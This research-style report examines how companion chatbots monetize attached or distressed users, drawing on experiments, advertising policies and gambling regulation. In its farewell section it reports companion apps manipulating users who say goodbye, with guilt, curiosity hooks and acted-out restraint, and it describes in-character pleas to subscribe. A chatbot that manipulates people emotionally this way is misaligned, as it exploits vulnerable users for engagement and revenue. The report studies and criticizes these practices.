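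### Paying to keep GPT-4o

A company can also charge for access to a particular model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. After users protested, it brought the model back for paying subscribers only, then retired it from ChatGPT altogether in February 2026.

In the autumn of 2025, GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT only to subscribers, so free users who were attached to it had to pay to get back something they had lost. The effect on these users resembles that of a tactic Joshi and colleagues call payment to avoid a loss, which they had not yet observed in chatbots. OpenAI probably did not plan to exploit users' attachment, since it had first withdrawn the model from everyone and restored access because people asked for it. Running an old model for a small group also costs money, which may be why OpenAI limited it to subscribers. A few months later,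 people who had paid to keep the model lost it too.

Google introduced promotional prices and a tool for importing old chats within days of the retirement to attract ChatGPT users to Gemini, according to Gadget Review's *Father Sues Google, Claiming Gemini Replaced Reality for Son*. A discount offered to everyone is ordinary competition, but it would have reached some people while they were grieving for a chatbot, and the import tool offered them a way to continue the conversation elsewhere.

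### Advertisements near distress

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. The labeled ads appear below replies for adults on the Free and low-cost Go plans. OpenAI said at launch that ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics.

In April the company loosened part of this rule. It no longer blocks ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, but still bars them from sensitive personal conversations, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

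The version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* dated November 20, 2026 covers all three kinds of emotionally intense use to some extent. It bans ads in conversations that show significant mental health distress, or emotional vulnerability such as grief, loneliness or relationship trouble. The ban extends to conversations that show "unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT", including exclusive attachment and the displacement of human support. That would cover some compulsive users, but not someone who just can't stop playing a word game. The policy also bans ads in conversations about a suicide or self-harm crisis, but it classes these as unsafe for advertisers' brands rather than sensitive for users.

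Software decides which conversations are eligible for ads, based on the subject, whether it is central, and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. A passing mention of a sensitive subject does not necessarily rule out an ad. That leaves difficult cases, such as a person who asks for a cheap recipe and adds that they are cooking for one now. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* doubts that a language model can reliably pick out sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. OpenAI plans for the possibility that some prohibited ads will get through, and says it will investigate any that do.

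The marketing software company SE Ranking submitted 50,006 commercial prompts in July 2026 and got an ad on about 26 percent of them, and on nearly 29 percent of those in its healthcare category. These rates show where ads appear, but they don't settle whether the protection works. Search Engine Journal explains that the prompts were shopping queries rather than personal health conversations, so the ads did not necessarily break any rule.

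The other measurement is closer to what a proper test would need. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and ethnic groups. They collected 3,602 ads in more than 127,000 conversations. The lower-income accounts were more likely to receive ads, regardless of the user's race. The same method could compare accounts that disclose a bereavement with accounts that don't.

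Critics of chatbot advertising raise objections that would remain even if a filter kept every ad out of distressed conversations. BMJ's *Advertising to the distressed* argues that companies turn what people confide into commercial data, so users exchange their data for emotional support and rarely notice. Keeping ads out of a sad conversation does not by itself limit what a company may learn from it. Figueroa would prohibit undisclosed promotional content in emotional exchanges, because people let their guard down when they believe that nobody is selling to them. That rule would allow OpenAI's labelled ads. The in-character sales appeal is a harder case, since it mentions a price openly but presents the purchase as an act of affection.

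### A break or a barrier

A usage limit may help some users. Someone who role-plays until four in the morning despite wanting to stop might welcome being cut off at midnight. A pause could also lead a distressed user to sleep or call a friend. If so, ChatGPT's unlimited text spares these users a sales prompt but also removes a stopping point that could help them.

But users can pay to skip most of these breaks. A limit with a paid "continue" button stops people who are willing to wait and lets through those who most want to go on, provided they can pay. A limit on compulsive use should instead stop the people who most want to go on. Mobile games have for years used energy timers that players can pay to skip. A company that meant its limit as a health measure would apply it to subscribers as well, or at least wouldn't offer to remove it as soon as it takes effect.

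The effect of a usage limit also depends on whether the user has other support. Chen and Hiniker found that some companions presented themselves as the only ones who truly understood the user, or suggested that family would not. Someone who believes this may have nobody to call when the messages run out. She is then left alone with her distress, and a subscription is the quickest relief available. A cap in the middle of a quarrel with the bot is worse, because the product helped cause the discomfort that payment relieves.

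These are arguments rather than findings. A company could test them by randomly showing users who reach a limit either a notice with an offer to pay or one with only a reset time. It could then compare how long each group stayed away, how much they spent, and how they felt the next day.

### Limits and offers in a crisis

OpenAI already tries to recognize users in crisis. Digital Watch's *Rare but real, mental health risks at ChatGPT scale* reports OpenAI's estimates that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis, mania or another mental health emergency in a given week, and that 0.15 percent discuss explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. O'Dowd's *ChatGPT* (2025) puts the number of users showing signs of distress and mania at more than a million a week. ChatGPT can move sensitive conversations to safer models. The advertising rules depend on a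 similar judgment about what a user is going through.

OpenAI's published rules for limits do not mention such a judgment, and the FAQ describes no exemption for a user in crisis. The advertising policy covers advertisers' placements, not OpenAI's own offers to upgrade. This gap is smaller for most free users because they have unlimited text, but it remains for those who have turned ads off. If one of them reaches the message limit while writing about suicide, nothing on the help page suggests she would see anything but the usual banner, which has one button for a paid upgrade and another for "Show ads". Choosing "Show ads" would give her more messages and, if the filter works, no ads in that conversation, but she is unlikely to know this.

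A provider might lift usage limits in a crisis without announcing it, since advertising the exemption would encourage people to fake distress to get free messages. This risk is one difficulty with proposals to make such exemptions compulsory. Withholding an upgrade offer is easier, because users gain nothing by faking a crisis to avoid seeing one.

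## Do distress and attachment make people more likely to pay?

Emotional appeals keep some people talking to a chatbot for longer. It is less certain that attachment makes people spend more, and even less certain that distress leads them to buy something they would otherwise have turned down. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a person can keep talking without spending anything, and a devoted user may subscribe whether or not she sees a prompt.

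### Farewells that keep people talking

The most direct experiments on emotional appeals concern how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) reports an audit of six leading apps, in which researchers said goodbye after four exchanges and collected 200 replies from each app. The share of replies that were emotionally manipulative was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.AI, 13.5 percent on Chai, and zero on Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing. Across all 1,200 replies, the share was 31 percent. The usual headline figure of 37 percent excludes Flourish.

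The team sorted the replies into six tactics. The bots told users they were leaving too soon, hinted at something they would miss, claimed that leaving would hurt the bot, pressed them with questions, ignored the goodbye, or acted out physically holding them back. The bots did this after four exchanges with a new account or a fresh chat, so the apps did not reserve these tactics for attached users.

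To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a bot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Each person randomly received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges, set in a fictional app, and rated on 100-point scales how likely they would be to stop using the app and whether the company should be liable.

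| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intent to quit the app | Company liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 58 |
| Hint of something more to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 64 |
| Acting out physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 76 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 61 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 66 |
| Bot says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 76 |

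All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. The hint increased the number of messages by more than 14 times the baseline, a large figure partly because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral farewell. The extra time was about 80 seconds.

Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the user said again that they were leaving, and many users were just being polite. Some of the added engagement therefore came from people who were trying to leave. De Freitas adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people chatting when they perceive manipulative intent.

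In a third experiment, with 1,160 adults, the hint worked equally well after 5-minute and 15-minute conversations, so it evidently can work without a bond. But the result does not show how an attached user would respond, because talking to an unfamiliar chatbot for ten more minutes is a poor proxy for using the same companion for two years.

Participants in these experiments had nothing to buy, so the results are about engagement rather than spending. Longer conversations could still lead to sales indirectly, by using up free messages. Under the daily quota of 50 messages in the plain limit notice, the strongest tactic would use about 7 percent of the quota each time.

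The in-character sales appeal most resembles the reply in which Jessie said she needed the user. That reply produced the smallest increase in messages and time, and it greatly increased people's intention to quit. The hint kept people longest and did not significantly raise the intention to quit or the perceived liability. If the same pattern holds for sales, a paywall that arouses curiosity, such as Replika's blurred pictures or Paradot's locked memories, could earn more than a plea and attract fewer complaints. But pleading might work better on someone with a real bond. Guilt played no measurable part in keeping participants in the chat, perhaps because they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes.

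### Does attachment raise spending?

People can become very attached to AI companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that active Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology the researchers asked about, and only a pet ranked higher. They also rated it as closer and more supportive than a close friend. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active companion users and found that loneliness predicted intimacy with the AI. The strength of this link varied with age and with how insecure people were in their attachments. These findings make it plausible that some users would pay a great deal to keep a companion, but they don't show what users actually spend.

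A randomized trial offers stronger evidence that a chatbot's behavior can make people want more AI companionship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal workings to make it more or less likely to befriend its user. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to different versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The friendlier versions raised people's sadness at ending conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and their intention to seek AI companionship by almost 6 points. Talking about emotional subjects rather than politics raised that intention by 7.5 points.

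Over the same month the friendlier versions became less appealing. People found them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions on the first day, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. About 23 percent of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and the friendlier versions made this pattern more common. A monthly subscription sold in the first week would therefore come up for renewal when much of the initial pleasure had faded but users were growing more reluctant to part with the bot. This might lead attached users to keep paying, but the trial measured attachment by feelings, intentions and whether people chose to say a final goodbye, not by payments.

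Companion apps often charge for memory, but in this trial it mostly had no effect on the outcomes, even though participants whose bot could draw on earlier chats noticed that it remembered them. A month may be too short for shared history to matter. Memory may also seem more valuable to paying users on the upgrade screen than in conversation. The most intensely friendly version was less appealing and produced less attachment than a moderately friendly one, which again suggests that making a bot friendlier does not necessarily sell more subscriptions.

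In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. They then stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each, from nothing to $10. This method gives people a reason to bid honestly, because a random draw sets the price and the bid only determines whether they buy. The bids were hypothetical, though, so nobody had to pay.

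Two versions of the model were trained further on people's stated preferences. Participants bid $0.33 and $0.43 more per week for these versions than for the standard model. The larger premium is about $1.86 a month. Both versions flattered users more and behaved more like a friend, but they also wrote longer and more specific replies, so the premium does not measure what people would pay for attachment.

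People seem to have rewarded useful detail more than warmth when they rated the conversations. Multiplying how much the training changed each trait by how strongly that trait predicted ratings gives a rough estimate of each trait's contribution on a 100-point scale: about 2.2 points for more specific answers, 1.1 for flattery and 0.7 for friend-like behavior. The researchers also found no sign that the trained models' advantage was different in conversations about emotional wellbeing. However, participants used unfamiliar models for only an hour, so the results cannot show what someone would pay to keep a companion they already love.

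### Compulsive users want different things

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive. In 125 entries, the main attraction was escapist role-play in fictional worlds. Another 86 involved a companion that the user treated as a real friend or partner, and 13 involved endless questions and answers. The researchers did not assign a type to the rest.

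Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55 percent described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts or behavior, 32 percent described conflict with other parts of life, and 23 percent described failed attempts to cut down. Deleting the app or otherwise trying to break the habit helped in 13 cases and did not help in 15. Some critics doubt "addiction" is the right word because they see too little evidence of serious impairment. The entries suggest at least some people have trouble stopping, but not how many, because the researchers looked for people who already thought they had a problem.

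The study did not measure spending, but its user types suggest that different compulsive users would respond to different offers. A role-player with a dozen stories under way may want unlimited messages and care little about any one character's memory. Someone attached to a single companion may care most about continuity. Role-players were the largest group, so research limited to people in love with a chatbot would miss many users who find it hard to stop.

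Companies can also appeal to fear of loss to keep an account rather than sell a subscription. Shen and colleagues quote a Character.AI screen that warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". One user found this "weirdly manipulative". A plea to pay for more time together makes much the same appeal.

### Why subscribers might look more attached

Paying could deepen attachment, so a survey finding that subscribers are much more attached to their companions than free users would not by itself show that attachment makes people pay. A subscription may strengthen the relationship by allowing more messages, giving the character a better memory and letting the user call it a partner. Someone who has paid for a year may also be reluctant to decide that the relationship means little.

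Selection also makes it hard to tell whether attachment leads people to pay. People who like a companion from the start are more likely both to subscribe and to become attached. Loneliness or a lot of free time could also lead to both. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found that people with strong attachment tendencies were often lonelier after a month of daily chatbot use, and that those who spent more time with the bot also tended to be lonelier. Lonely people may have chosen to chat more, or chatting may have taken time away from other people.

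Surveys of current users also miss those who left. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes studied loneliness among 404 regular users of companion chatbots, and Ciriello and colleagues also surveyed active users. Someone who subscribed while distressed, regretted it and deleted the app the next week would be unlikely to appear in either sample.

Attached users may also pay more often because heavy use exposes them to more offers. Suppose every offer has a 1 percent chance of producing a sale, whoever sees it. If attached users see 20 offers a month and casual users see two, about 18 percent of attached users would subscribe that month, compared with 2 percent of casual users. Attached users would be about nine times as likely to pay, even though no single offer was more persuasive to them. To separate the effect of seeing more offers from the effect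 of attachment, purchase records would need to include every offer a user declined as well as every sale.

This does not make the higher spending harmless, because a company that shows ten times as many offers to its most attached users will still take more of their money. But the remedy would be different, because reducing exposure would require a cap on the number of offers rather than a ban on emotional language, which would address persuasion.

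### Does distress change the decision to buy?

Distress could make a user more or less likely to pay. An upset user may pay for quick relief, especially when everyone else they could talk to is asleep. Another may be too exhausted to find a bank card, or too worried about money to spend any. Laboratory evidence that sad people pay more for ordinary goods would not settle the question, because a chatbot user may be paying to relieve the sadness itself, and because sadness induced by a film is milder than sadness after a breakup.

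Experiments on dark patterns show more clearly that the design of an offer can change what people agree to. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2021 study by the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, in which subtle dark patterns more than doubled the likelihood that people would sign up for a dubious service. Less educated people were more susceptible to these subtle designs. Aggressive designs provoked a backlash, though angry customers may still pay. Because the experiment compared interfaces and not people's moods, it supports concern about an offer's wording more than its timing.

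Shi and colleagues also showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants often did not notice flattery and politeness used as tactics, or regarded them as normal chatbot behavior. Most resisted manipulation that they recognized as deceptive, but a few accepted or even preferred it when it felt comforting. Upset users might be especially likely to accept comforting manipulation, but the study did not test this.

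*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the closest test of whether a chatbot can sell products. It asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the catalog as sponsored. When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 percent of participants chose one. When a chatbot merely listed them first, 26.8 percent did, which was not a significant increase. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2 percent did.

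Warning participants and labeling the books "Sponsored" lowered this only to 55.5 percent, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Similarly, the in-character sales appeal may still persuade users even though it states a price and openly asks for a subscription.

However, choosing between free books is different from deciding to spend money, so the researchers also offered each participant $1 to give up the chosen book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The chatbot had changed which book people picked, but it had no detectable effect on whether they preferred the book to the dollar. Deciding whether to pay for a companion at all is closer to this second choice.

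Salvi and colleagues then told participants which books were sponsored and let them decide again. In the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The experiment did not put anyone in distress, and the chatbot was recommending someone else's product, whereas a companion chatbot that asks for a subscription is selling its own companionship to a person who may have few alternatives that night.

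### Testing the moment of the offer

None of these experiments varied when an offer arrived. A companion app could test this without making anyone sad by randomizing the timing of offers it already shows. When its software recognized a conversation about a breakup or bereavement, it would show half of those users the plain limit notice immediately. The other half would get more free messages that night and see the same offer two days later. The company would run the same test in calm conversations to measure how much an immediate offer increases sales when users aren't upset. It would exclude anyone in a crisis.

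The company should compare total sales after 30 days, not sales on the night, because distress might only bring forward a purchase that the user would have made anyway. If the offer had increased purchases by then, and the increase was larger in distressed conversations than in calm ones, distress would have produced sales that would not otherwise have happened. A further comparison could test the wording, though an ethics committee might reasonably refuse to let anyone send the in-character sales appeal to a grieving person.

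More sales would not prove harm, because a user might subscribe on a bad night and be glad of it a month later, particularly if the bot made her less lonely. The company would therefore need to ask buyers on a calmer day whether they would make the same choice again, and to record refunds and cancellations before the first renewal. It should also ask people who did not buy, since some may wish they had. Refunds alone would understate regret, because customers who are embarrassed or cannot find the refund page rarely request a refund.

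The test would have to be large. If 2 percent of users normally buy and the company wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 3 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, it needs about 3,800 users in each of the two distressed groups. To detect an effect of timing that is one percentage point larger in distressed conversations than in calm ones, it needs about 6,900 users in each of four groups, or almost 28,000 people. Only about 140 to 210 people in each of those groups would buy, which is a small sample for measuring regret. A popular app could recruit enough users fairly quickly, but academics would need its cooperation and sales records.

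## What do gambling and games show about offers made to people losing control?

No experiment has tested whether chatbot users buy more when in distress. Gambling research comes closer, because betting companies record every deposit and wager and psychiatrists recognize gambling disorder as a diagnosis. Most studies identify problem gamblers with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), which asks nine questions about the past year, such as whether the person has borrowed money to gamble or whether gambling has caused them stress. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more indicates problem gambling.

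### Who the money comes from

Online gambling companies earn most of their revenue from a small minority of customers. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, analyzed a year of transactions from 139,152 British accounts at seven operators. They ranked customers by amount staked and calculated each group's share of revenue.

| Customers, ranked by amount staked | Share of revenue |
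|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | 37.4 percent |
| Top 5 percent | 66.9 percent |
| Top 20 percent | 89.2 percent |
| Bottom 50 percent | 0.5 percent |

Everyone in the top 1 percent staked more than £70,000 in the year, and a typical member lost a few thousand pounds. But account records do not show who has a gambling problem. Forrest and McHale cite Australian research in which only 7 to 12 percent of people who gambled beyond suggested safe limits experienced harm.

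Surveys can link spending to gambling problems, though less precisely. *2023 CT Problem Gambling Prevalence Survey* (Volberg, 2024) estimated that the 1.8 percent of Connecticut adults who were problem gamblers accounted for 21.5 percent of gambling revenue. Their share was 12.4 percent for lotteries and 51 percent for sports betting. Only 12 percent of the people invited took the survey, and only about a tenth of the 5,239 respondents bet on sports, so the sports figure is especially uncertain.

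*Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, reports a slightly lower overall estimate from a Finnish study, in which the 2.8 percent of gamblers with a gambling problem accounted for 18.8 percent of spending. Half of all spending came from the top 4.2 percent of spenders, and 29 percent of them had a gambling problem. High spending is therefore a warning sign, but most of the biggest spenders in that study did not meet the definition of a gambling problem.

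Much higher estimates of the share of revenue from problem gamblers usually include people at risk of a gambling problem. NHPR's *Most casino revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem gamblers* (2024) reports that 90 percent of the state's casino revenue came from problem or at-risk gamblers. In Connecticut, adding at-risk gamblers raises the share from 21.5 to about 71 percent.

All these survey estimates depend on what people remember spending. When researchers asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost in the past 30 days, only 4.1 percent came within 10 percent of the true figure. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, which uses Norwegian account records, adds that heavy spenders are probably underrepresented in surveys and tend to underestimate their losses.

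### What offers and direct messages do

The best direct test of marketing to existing gamblers is a field experiment by Rockloff, Browne and colleagues, *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (2026). They recruited regular Australian sports and race bettors who were willing to stop receiving marketing. They told a randomly chosen group to opt out of emails, texts, notifications and calls from every betting company they used, while the rest kept receiving them. Participants reported their betting every 48 hours for two weeks.

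| Average result | Still receiving marketing | Opted out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets over two weeks | 12.5 | 9.6 | 23 percent fewer |
| Spending over two weeks (Australian dollars) | 185.50 | 113.40 | 39 percent less |
| Harms reported per 48 hours | 0.77 | 0.25 | 67 percent fewer |

The harms included distress about betting. Both groups bet most on weekends and around major events, so the messages seem to have increased betting at times when people already bet, without leading them to bet at other times.

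However, the true effect may be smaller. The researchers excluded 151 people who were assigned to opt out but did not send proof that they had, which left 96 in that group and 131 in the other. People who unsubscribe from every bookmaker and send in screenshots may be better at controlling their betting. At the start, 59 percent of the remaining opt-out group bet on races weekly, compared with 70 percent of the other group. The act of opting out may also have prompted some participants to take a break from betting. The team had not registered its analysis in advance and calls it exploratory.

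Other studies also link marketing to more gambling but cannot establish cause. *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?*, a systematic review, describes a 2019 study that linked more betting to direct messages, television advertisements and stake-back offers, which refund a losing bet. In two surveys analyzed in *The association between gambling marketing and unplanned gambling spend*, almost a third of current gamblers said marketing had prompted unplanned spending, as did almost nine in ten of those with gambling problems.

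Marketing may affect people with gambling problems more strongly than it affects others, or they may receive more of it because companies send more offers to customers who bet heavily. It is similarly unclear whether users attached to a chatbot respond more strongly to upgrade offers or receive more of them.

### How well markers of harm work

A marker of harm is a behavior in account data, such as long night sessions or rising spending, that suggests a customer is losing control. To find useful markers, researchers ask customers to complete a questionnaire, the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), then train software to predict each customer's score from recent betting.

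Auer and Griffiths (2026), in *Using Machine‑Learning Algorithms to Predict Self‑Reported Problem Gambling*, tried to predict which customers of a North American gambling site were problem gamblers. They excluded people who only played lotteries, leaving 963 customers, of whom 17 percent were problem gamblers. The strongest predictors included how often people deposited money in a single session, how much they bet in a day and how long they played. Given a randomly chosen problem gambler and a randomly chosen other customer, their best model would give the problem gambler the higher score about 79 percent of the time.

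The model flagged only 52 percent of the problem gamblers. Of all the customers it flagged, 23 percent had a gambling problem, only slightly more than the 17 percent expected from flagging people at random.

Models in a study of 1,470 Australian bettors did better, identifying 65 to 76 percent of high-risk customers, according to the researchers' summary, *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors* (University of Sydney). Of the customers the models flagged, 33 to 50 percent were high-risk. Thirty days of account data worked about as well as six months. Adding two survey questions, on how satisfied people were with their gambling and how many betting accounts they had, improved the models considerably. The researchers recommend using the results to offer support, not to label anyone a problem gambler.

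In *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Murch, French and Kairouz (2025) showed 107 Canadian online gamblers charts of imaginary tools for detecting gambling problems, to find out how accurate they wanted such tools to be. On average, participants thought a tool was ready for use if it caught about 74 percent of people with problems and correctly cleared about 69 percent of everyone else. They also considered a tool less fair if it worked worse for older or younger people. Real tools can have this fault, and can become less accurate as customers' behavior changes.

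Even a tool that met this standard would produce many false alarms if few of a chatbot's users were losing control. Suppose 200 of an app's 10,000 users, or 2 percent, are. The tool would flag 148 of them, along with about 3,040 of the other 9,800. Only about one in 22 flagged users would be losing control. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the company does next. Someone wrongly flagged loses little if the app stops showing upgrade offers for a week, but much more if it locks her account or suggests that she is addicted.

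### The British rules

Britain requires online gambling companies to act on markers of harm. The Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* rule is a condition of their licenses, so a company that breaks it can be fined or lose its license. Companies must monitor each customer from the day the account opens, using at least these indicators:

- how much the customer spends
- patterns in that spending
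- time spent gambling
- gambling behavior
- contact that the customer starts
- use of tools for managing gambling
- other signs in the account

A gambling company's response must match the number and strength of the warning signs. The company may start with a mild step and do more if that fails, but it must take strong action immediately when appropriate and end the relationship with the customer if necessary. It must also check whether its actions change customers' behavior, and compare the number of customers it contacts with published rates of problem gambling. This comparison makes it harder to claim that almost none of its customers are at risk.

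When a customer shows strong indicators of harm, the company must stop marketing to them and block them from taking up new bonus offers. It must use automated processes to act on these indicators promptly. An employee must then review each case, and the customer can contest the decision.

The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023) explains that the ban covers direct and targeted marketing, free bets, free spins and matched deposits. The ban is unlikely to cover game features that are available to every customer and applied at random. It also doesn't automatically cancel a bonus the customer has already begun to earn. For example, someone who has spent £25 toward an offer that requires £50 is not receiving a new offer, but the company must still consider whether letting them finish would be responsible.

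The main weakness is that each company defines "strong indicators of harm" for itself. A company that sets the threshold too high can keep marketing to people already in trouble, although the Commission can examine its processes.

The Commission has since limited bonuses for all customers, not just those showing signs of harm. Under rules announced in March 2025 and in force since January 2026, a company cannot require customers to bet a bonus more than ten times before withdrawing winnings. A £10 bonus that once required £500 of bets can now require no more than £100. The rules also ban promotions that require customers to try more than one type of gambling, such as a sports bet that earns free spins on a slot machine. Because these limits apply to everyone, they also protect people whom detection software misses.

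### A fine for marketing to excluded customers

On November 2, 2021, before the current customer interaction rules were in place, Sky Betting and Gaming emailed customers an offer of 100 free spins if they bet £5 at its online casino, Sky Vegas. The recipients included 41,395 people who had self-excluded, meaning they had asked the company to bar them from gambling, and another 249,159 who had unsubscribed from marketing emails.

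The Commission investigated and, in March 2022, announced a fine of £1.17 million, about £4 for each person who should not have received the email. It did not have to prove that anyone had gambled because of the email. The company did not need software to discover who was vulnerable, because the self-excluded customers had already told it. A chatbot company likewise needs no detection system to stop sending offers to someone who has turned them off.

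### American lawsuits over VIP programs and personalized offers

In the United States, gamblers themselves have brought several cases. Some concern VIP hosts, the employees who keep in touch with a company's highest-spending customers, often by text message, and offer them bonuses. Like a companion chatbot, a host can combine friendly conversation with selling.

A Pennsylvania lawsuit accuses FanDuel and DraftKings of deliberately fueling addiction through VIP programs and microbetting, which lets people bet on individual moments in a game (Conneller, 2026, *FanDuel, DraftKings Seek to End Lawsuit*). In July 2026, the companies asked the court in Philadelphia to dismiss the case, which concerns two gamblers (Dawson, 2026, *FanDuel and DraftKings move to dismiss Philadelphia gambling addiction lawsuit*).

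Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges* describes a newer suit, a proposed class action in federal court in Massachusetts. The suit claims that DraftKings used artificial intelligence to identify vulnerable gamblers who tended to lose, then sent them promotions to make them bet more. Tupikova (2026) reported on the case in early October in *Bettor Sues DraftKings, Alleging Its AI Model Steered Promotions to Likely Losers*. Researchers have found no evidence of this kind of targeting in chatbots.

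In November, Tupikova (2026) reported in *FanDuel and DraftKings Sued in Louisiana Over Betting App Design* that three New Orleans bettors had filed a proposed class action calling the FanDuel and DraftKings apps defective products. A court would have to approve the class before the plaintiffs could represent other customers. The companies say they provide tools to help addicted gamblers slow down, according to CBS News' *Sports betting apps prod and entice fans*.

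An earlier case shows how difficult such claims can be to win. Sam Antar sued BetMGM, saying that its VIP host had kept sending him bonuses although he was a compulsive gambler. A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the suit in 2024 because state law did not require casinos to protect compulsive gamblers from their own betting. The newer suits rely on other legal grounds, such as product liability. If the companies have to hand over documents in those suits, the plaintiffs could learn how the companies chose who received offers.

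### How games sell continued play

Mobile games are closer to chatbots than betting is, because most players pay for something to use inside the app and cannot win money. Many games use energy timers. A player might start with five lives, lose one after each failed attempt, and then either wait half an hour for each life to return or pay to restore them immediately. A chatbot's usage limit works similarly when users can pay to remove it.

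Games can also make an offer right after a loss. A player who narrowly fails a puzzle may see a button offering five extra moves for some of the game's currency. The price is small, the player has just put effort into the attempt, and refusing means starting again. A paywall in the middle of an argument with a companion chatbot works similarly.

Loot boxes are bundles of virtual items whose contents players see only after paying, as with the gacha draws in Linky. Players often buy loot boxes with in-app currency.

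In *Predatory Monetisation?*, Petrovskaya and Zendle (2022) asked 1,104 players to describe purchases they considered misleading, aggressive or unfair. They sorted the answers into 35 techniques in eight groups, including game designs that push players to spend, in-app currency, and charges for basic conveniences. Their list shows what players object to, but not how much each technique increases spending or whether it harms people who are losing control.

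Research on loot boxes links spending to gambling problems. *Secondary analysis of loot box data* (Close, Spicer and colleagues, 2021) pooled surveys of more than 7,000 loot-box buyers. The top 5 percent of spenders produced about half of the revenue, and nearly a third of those spenders were problem gamblers. Loot boxes may encourage gambling, or they may attract people who already gamble heavily.

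Brooks and Clark (2023), in *The gamblers of the future?*, followed young adults for six months to see whether loot box spending or gambling came first. Those who did not gamble at the start were more likely to begin if they had spent money on loot boxes. Existing gambling is therefore less likely to explain the whole link, although a general attraction to risk could still lead people to both. The findings apply most clearly to apps like Linky that sell random rewards, and provide little evidence about chatbots that charge for extra messages.

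### Breaks, limits and pop-up messages

Gambling researchers have also tested ways to interrupt people, with mixed results. Auer and Griffiths review studies in which players spent less after setting their own limits, being reminded that they had reached those limits, or getting personalized messages about high losses or gambling at night. But people who choose to set a limit may already want to cut down, so they might have spent less anyway.

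*Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) reports a trial that randomly assigned 4,328 online gamblers in Finland to receive a prompt to set a deposit limit or no prompt. Of those prompted, 45 percent set a limit, compared with 6.5 percent of the others. Yet the two groups lost similar amounts over the next 90 days, possibly because many people set limits too high to affect them. A chatbot company could similarly report that thousands of users had turned on a spending limit, even if the limits hadn't reduced anyone's spending.

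Pop-up messages can affect gamblers' behavior, but the effect is often tiny. *Is "Pop-up" Messaging in Online Slot Machine Gambling Effective as a Responsible Gambling Strategy?* (Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths, 2014) examined a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot games. Players stopped at that point in 5 of about 4,200 long sessions before the message was introduced, and in 45 of a similar number afterwards, or about 1 percent.

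Breaks may make people more eager to continue. *Breaks in Play* (Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment in which 141 students played computer blackjack with no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. The eight-minute break increased their craving to play. The students were not problem gamblers and the breaks were short, so a chatbot pause until morning may not have the same effect. But the result weakens the argument that any usage limit is a healthy break.

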